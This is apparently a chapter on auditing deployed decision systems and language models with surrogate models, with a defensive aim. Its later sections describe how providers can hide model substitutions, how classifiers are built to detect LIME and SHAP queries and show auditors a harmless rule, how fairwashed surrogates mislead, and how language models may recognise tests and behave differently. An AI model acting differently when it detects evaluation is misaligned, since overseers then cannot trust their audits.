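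Such a test would need more models than most of these studies had. Suppose auditors find 50% of the flaws without a surrogate and 70% with one. With 24 flawed models for each method, as many as Liu and Yang used, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 27 points. With 90 for each method, the margin would be about 14 points. Testing both methods on the same models would probably narrow the margin further. Running the same auditor several times on each model would help little if its runs agreed as closely as Astra's did.

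## Deployed systems: what providers allow, change and conceal

Some deployed systems do not accept queries from outsiders. An auditor of a court's risk score may have only records of the people scored, their scores and what they did afterwards. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) used surrogates to audit systems from records like these.

### Comparing a score with what happened

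The auditor fits two models of the same transparent kind. The *mimic model* is an ordinary fitted surrogate, trained to predict the score from each person's characteristics. The *outcome model* is trained on the same characteristics to predict what the person did, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The auditor uses the outcome model for comparison, although in the loan example a model fitted to repayment records was useless as a copy of the bank's model.

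Each model is a sum of separate curves, one per characteristic (with extra terms for pairs where needed):

prediction = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ).

The auditor can therefore compare the models one characteristic at a time by subtracting the outcome model's curve from the mimic model's. If the mimic model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default for renters and the outcome model adds 0.2, the lender's score puts renters' log-odds of default 0.3 higher than their repayments justify. The two models must use the same scale, so Tan and colleagues first rescaled any scores that did not rise in line with the log-odds of the outcome.

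The method was checked on two scores whose workings were already partly known. The first was a simple formula for judging whether a person stopped by the New York police had a weapon, which gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic model recovered exactly these numbers. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The mimic model gave no weight to the eight characteristics that the police said they had left out, including race and sex.

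The main target was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request.

| Characteristic | COMPAS compared with recorded reoffending |
|---|---|
| Number of earlier offences | About the same effect |
| Race | Too high for Black defendants, too low for white defendants |
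| Age 18 or 19 | Too low |
| Sex | Too high for women, too low for men |

Some of these differences are estimated from few people, since only 3% of the defendants were aged 18 to 20 and 19% were women. Records of reoffending may also be biased. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model overstates their risk, and the true racial difference is larger than the one in the table.

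The second case was Lending Club, an online lender that published its ratings and the outcomes of its loans. For loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more than it did later. The lender's ratings only weakly reflected this difference. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have updated its model with a delay. They were not looking for this problem, and the method's main attraction is that it can find problems nobody thought to test for.

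### When the records leave something out

COMPAS uses 137 items from a questionnaire, and ProPublica's data lack many of them. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on drug use. They reject all attempts to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's data alone, including one that used the same general kind of additive model as Tan and colleagues. A surrogate that lacks an input will attribute that input's effect to whatever is correlated with it.

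Suppose a score adds 2 points for unemployment and ignores ethnicity, and that 60% of group A and 30% of group B are unemployed. If the records omit employment, the mimic model attributes 1.2 points to being in group A and 0.6 to being in group B, a gap of 0.6. The outcome model lacks the same input, so it has the same kind of error. If unemployment really raises the risk by 2 points, the two gaps cancel. If it raises the risk by only 1 point, the outcome model's gap is 0.3, and a difference of 0.3 remains.

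The comparison thus removes only some of the distortion that Rudin and colleagues object to. The score in the example still has a real fault, because it gives too much weight to unemployment and this harms group A more. An auditor who reported that the score penalises ethnicity would still have the reason wrong. Tan and colleagues deliberately give the mimic model race and sex, even when the target does not use them, to find out whether the scores differ by group. Records can reasonably be used to test this, but it is much harder to learn from them why the scores differ.

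Tan and colleagues also offer a test for missing inputs. If both the score and the outcome depend on something absent from the data, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make large errors about the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, small but clearly above zero, while for the other three scores it was close to zero. The mimic models' predictions of the COMPAS score were also off by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, however flexible the models were, and adding 3,000 people to the training data barely helped. The COMPAS findings are therefore less well supported than those for Lending Club. However, the test would miss an input that changes the score without predicting the outcome, which is the kind of arbitrary penalty auditors fear, because it would raise only the mimic model's errors.

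Rudin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by looking only at the lowest score for each age. They assumed that at most ages at least one person has the least risky answer to every other question, so the lowest scores show the effect of age alone. They found a curved effect, and estimated that ten more years lower the general score by 0.56 for a 20-year-old but by only 0.21 for a 55-year-old. The score's documentation describes a linear effect, which ProPublica had assumed when it concluded that COMPAS penalises Black defendants. After subtracting the curve, Rudin and colleagues found that the score does not necessarily depend on race. They admit that only the makers of COMPAS could confirm their assumptions. With access to the score, an auditor could have settled much of this dispute by submitting pairs of questionnaires that differ in one answer.

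### What providers allow

Auditors can usually query language models, but newer models often return less information. In a developers' forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano accepts a request for the 20 most likely words at each step. For the GPT-5 series, a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a developer reported that these two models returned them with reasoning switched off, but not when the developer also required answers in a fixed format. Among Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not, according to the forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*.

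These are individual users' reports, and they concern models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4. An auditor can check with one test query whether a current model returns log-probabilities. If it doesn't, she needs many more queries to measure small effects. In the first section's example, changing a word lowers the probability of "yes" from 62% to 55%. With log-probabilities, she needs one query for each version of the question, but with text alone she needs about 380 replies to each version before a drop of that size exceeds its margin of error. Switching off reasoning to get log-probabilities is a poor solution if customers use the model with reasoning on, because she would then be auditing a different configuration.

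Terms of service are another obstacle, because they commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the developer's output. A surrogate that an auditor keeps private arguably falls outside this ban, since it doesn't compete with anyone's product, but the auditor would be unwise to rely on that interpretation without written permission.

Technical measures against copying affect auditors too. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the detectors that flagged machine-generated follow-up questions could hardly distinguish between normal traffic and queries from a fixed pool of existing prompts. An auditor who uses her surrogate to rank existing prompts is therefore less likely to lose her account than one who uses a program to write new prompts.

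Some of the defences hide a statistical signal in the target's answers so that the provider can later recognise a model trained on them. The signal did little harm to the surrogates, but attempts to remove it did much more. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased the answers before training, the surrogate's fidelity fell by more than half for all three defences, in one case from 0.377 to 0.173. Translating the answers into French and back reduced it to below 0.09. An honest auditor has no reason to hide where her data came from, so she should train on the answers as she received them.

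Hartmann and colleagues cite Appendix 3.5 of the European Union's code of practice as an example of a policy that reflects independent auditing. The code concerns general-purpose AI models, so it offers little help to someone auditing a court's risk score or a bank's loan model. Researchers have also proposed *safe harbours*, in which a provider promises not to sue or suspend people who test its systems in good faith. To protect surrogate audits, the promise would have to cover training a model on the system's answers as well as querying the system.

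### A target that changes

A surrogate describes the system that answered the auditor's queries, which may not be the system running a month later. Providers update and withdraw models. OpenAI announced that it would shut down the chat versions of GPT-5.1 on 23 July 2026 and GPT-5.2 on 10 August 2026, each about eight months after its release. When a shutdown is announced, the auditor at least knows when her surrogate will stop being useful. If the provider updates the model without notice, she may blame the surrogate for a failed prediction that was correct for the earlier version.

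A provider may also send some queries to a cheaper model. Suppose the advertised model gives dangerous advice in 2% of its replies to a set of prompts and the cheaper one in 12%. If 30% of queries go to the cheaper model, the auditor measures 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%, and a surrogate fitted to the replies learns a mixture of the two models. The 5% correctly describes what customers receive, but it is not the rate of either model alone.

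Replies also vary by chance, so the auditor needs a way to tell a substitution from ordinary randomness. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) introduces a test for an auditor who can run the advertised model on her own computer. She asks for random output, such as a colour, six coin flips or a number from 1 to 100, because two models that answer ordinary questions equally well may still favour different colours.

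At each step, the auditor sends a prompt to the provider and has her own copy answer the same prompt eight times. A scoring function T gives higher values to replies that seem more typical of a substitute. She then places a bet that multiplies her imaginary stake by

9 · T(x) / (T(x) + T(y₁) + … + T(y₈)),

where x is the provider's reply and y₁, …, y₈ are her own copy's. If T is 3 for the provider's reply and 1 for each of the others, her stake grows by a factor of 27/11, or about 2.5. If the provider really runs the advertised model, its reply is just one of nine interchangeable replies, so the factor averages exactly 1, however badly she chose T. As with the betting method for failure rates, she can check after every query and raises the alarm when her stake has grown twentyfold. She can also choose the next prompt by what has paid off so far.

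The advertised model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The substitutes were two copies stored at lower numerical precision and a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters. The smaller model answered either 30% of all queries or half of those about colours and numbers. In another scenario, the provider changed the advertised model's settings to favour its most common replies, which raised the share of the most frequent colour from 23% to 44%.

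| Scoring function | Queries until alarm, substitute model | Queries until alarm, changed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted in advance to one suspected substitute | 23 to 50 | No alarm |
| Learned during the audit | 36 to 218 | 78 to 130 |

The score fitted in advance was fitted to only one of the three substitutes, but it was also the fastest at detecting the other two. Guessing the wrong cheap model therefore did no serious harm, but the score failed when the settings were changed instead of the model, because this moved the replies away from the substitute it was fitted to. To fix this, Bortolato divides the stake between a score fitted in advance and one that learns. When there was a substitute, the combination needed at most 16 more queries than the faster of the two scores. It detected the changed settings after 95 queries.

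Choosing prompts adaptively rather than at random cut the number of queries by up to 61%. The replies being compared had to be to the same prompt, however. When the test compared the provider's reply with local replies to another prompt chosen at random, it raised a false alarm in every run.

These were small open models and the routing was simulated, so the figures may not apply to a commercial service. Bortolato's test also needs a copy of the advertised model, which no outsider has for GPT or Claude. For those, an auditor could collect replies at the start and use them in place of the local copy's, if she uses each stored reply only once. Fifty later checks would need at least 400 stored replies. She could detect a change in the service since she began, but not a substitute used from the start.

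### A local surrogate and how to fool it

In the cases so far, the provider changed the target system for reasons unrelated to the audit. A provider that wants to hide a problem might give auditors different answers than it gives other users, and a widely used surrogate method makes this easy.

The method is LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It explains a single decision by fitting a very simple surrogate to the target's behaviour around one input. To explain why a classifier assigned an email to a category, LIME makes many copies of the email with random words deleted and records the target's answer to each. It then fits a linear model g by minimising

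Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the target's answer to the altered copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like the original. The model may use only a few words, and their coefficients are the explanation. It does not need to be right about any other email.

This can reveal a flaw that an accuracy figure does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. Its decisions depended on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. However, the method uses many queries. In one timed example, it sent 5,000 altered copies to explain a single prediction, five times the query budget in Hartmann and colleagues' example.

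The altered copies also look artificial, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited. They began with classifiers that decide by one sensitive attribute alone, such as labelling every African American defendant high risk. They then trained a detector to separate real records from the kind LIME produces, and combined the two:

- if the input looks real, use the biased rule;
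- if it looks artificial, use a harmless rule based on an unrelated feature.

They did the same for SHAP, a related method that replaces some of an input's features with typical values and takes its weights from game theory. The table shows how often the harmless feature displaced the sensitive one at the top of the explanation.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates of American communities | 100% | 100% |
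| German credit applicants | 91% | 85% |

On real records, the classifiers built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the biased rule. Those built to fool SHAP matched it in 75% to 91% of cases, so fooling SHAP changed some actual decisions. Even an imperfect detector fooled LIME once its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8, and it began to affect SHAP's explanations at about 0.45.

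The loan auditor of the first section would have been easy to deceive. She set 30 yes-or-no entries by coin toss, so her 400 applications did not resemble those of real applicants. A bank could have recognised them and answered with a fair model. Her surrogate would have copied that model, and her verification queries would have confirmed that the copy was accurate.

But the model still applies the biased rule to every real case, so an auditor who submits 200 genuine records and counts the answers can see, without any explanation method, that it labels every African American defendant high risk. Slack and colleagues also found that classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so using two methods that alter inputs differently helps against an opponent who prepared for only one. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to foil such attacks.

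### Surrogates that the provider supplies

A company can also leave the target model unchanged and give the auditor a misleading surrogate. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. For example, if rejected applicants demand an explanation, the company might offer a short list of rules that matches most of its model's decisions but is noticeably fairer than the model.

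To find such lists, Aïvodji and colleagues searched for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · length,

where disagreement is the share of the model's decisions that the rules get wrong and unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A larger β gives a fairer list that is less faithful. From the many lists they found, they chose the most faithful one that at least halved the gap.

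| Data | Model's gap | Rule list's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A fidelity of 75% might make an auditor suspicious, but misleading explanations can be much more faithful than that. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) used logistic regressions that were at least 50% less unfair than the models they were supposed to explain. Their fidelity was above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% on four datasets, only slightly lower than that of honest explanations of the same kind. They were about as faithful for people whose data had not been used to fit them, and even to other models. An auditor therefore cannot reliably detect such explanations by measuring fidelity, even on a new sample of people.

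A fidelity score is weak evidence here because a surrogate can score high while hiding how the model treats a small group. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and women are a tenth of the applicants. A surrogate that matches the model except for wrongly approving another 20% of the women would approve 60% of both groups and show no gap. It would disagree with the model about only 2% of applicants, so its fidelity would be 98%. The smaller the group, the less fidelity falls when a surrogate hides such a gap.

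Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the whole range of unfairness among surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If surrogates with 98% fidelity have gaps anywhere from 0 to 0.4, the gap of the surrogate the company chose to present is useless as evidence. This range is similar to the version-space intervals in the theory section, but it allows the surrogates some error. When the gap is in decisions, the auditor can more easily calculate it from the target's own answers.

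### Models that recognise tests

Slack and colleagues had to build a detector and attach it to their model, but a language model may detect tests without anyone intending it to. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have repeatedly reported that advanced language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some mention this in their written reasoning. Signs of a test prompt include tidy scenarios, invented names and requests that no customer would make. Recognising a test matters to an auditor only if the model then behaves differently.

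She can check for this by taking requests from real conversations and writing a test-like version of each that asks for the same thing. If the model gives harmful answers to 5% of 400 real requests and 1% of the 400 test-like versions, the 4-point difference is well outside its margin of error of about 2.4 points. She should then discard the test-like data and fit her surrogate only to answers to realistic prompts. If the two rates are equal, she has ruled out a large difference for this kind of request, but the model may still recognise features that both versions share.

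### Defences and what they assume

The simplest defence against selective answers, whether a company arranged them or a model learned to give them, is to use realistic inputs. This works only if the auditor can get genuine records or conversations, which privacy law may prevent. It also fails if the provider can recognise her by her account, address or query timing, because the provider can then give her special answers whatever she asks.

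To prevent that, she can spread her queries over accounts that look like those of normal customers. This conflicts with the earlier advice to announce an audit so that nobody mistakes it for theft. Announcing the audit reduces the risk of suspension but makes special treatment more likely. As a possible compromise, the provider could agree to an audit some time in the coming year without learning which accounts the auditor will use. She would have to trust the provider to keep its promise and not search its logs for her. A regulator with legal powers would depend much less on the provider's goodwill than a university group would.

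The strongest check uses decisions the system made when no auditor was involved. The COMPAS scores that Tan and colleagues analysed came from real court cases, so nobody could have produced them to please an auditor. Records like these do not let an auditor choose the inputs, but she can resubmit some of the cases and compare the new answers with the originals. Suppose a bank's model refused 60 of 100 past applicants and now approves 40 of those 60. Either the bank has changed the model or it is treating the auditor's queries differently. If the decisions are recent and the bank states that it has made no changes, it needs to explain the difference. This check requires records complete enough to recreate the original inputs, which the COMPAS data were not.
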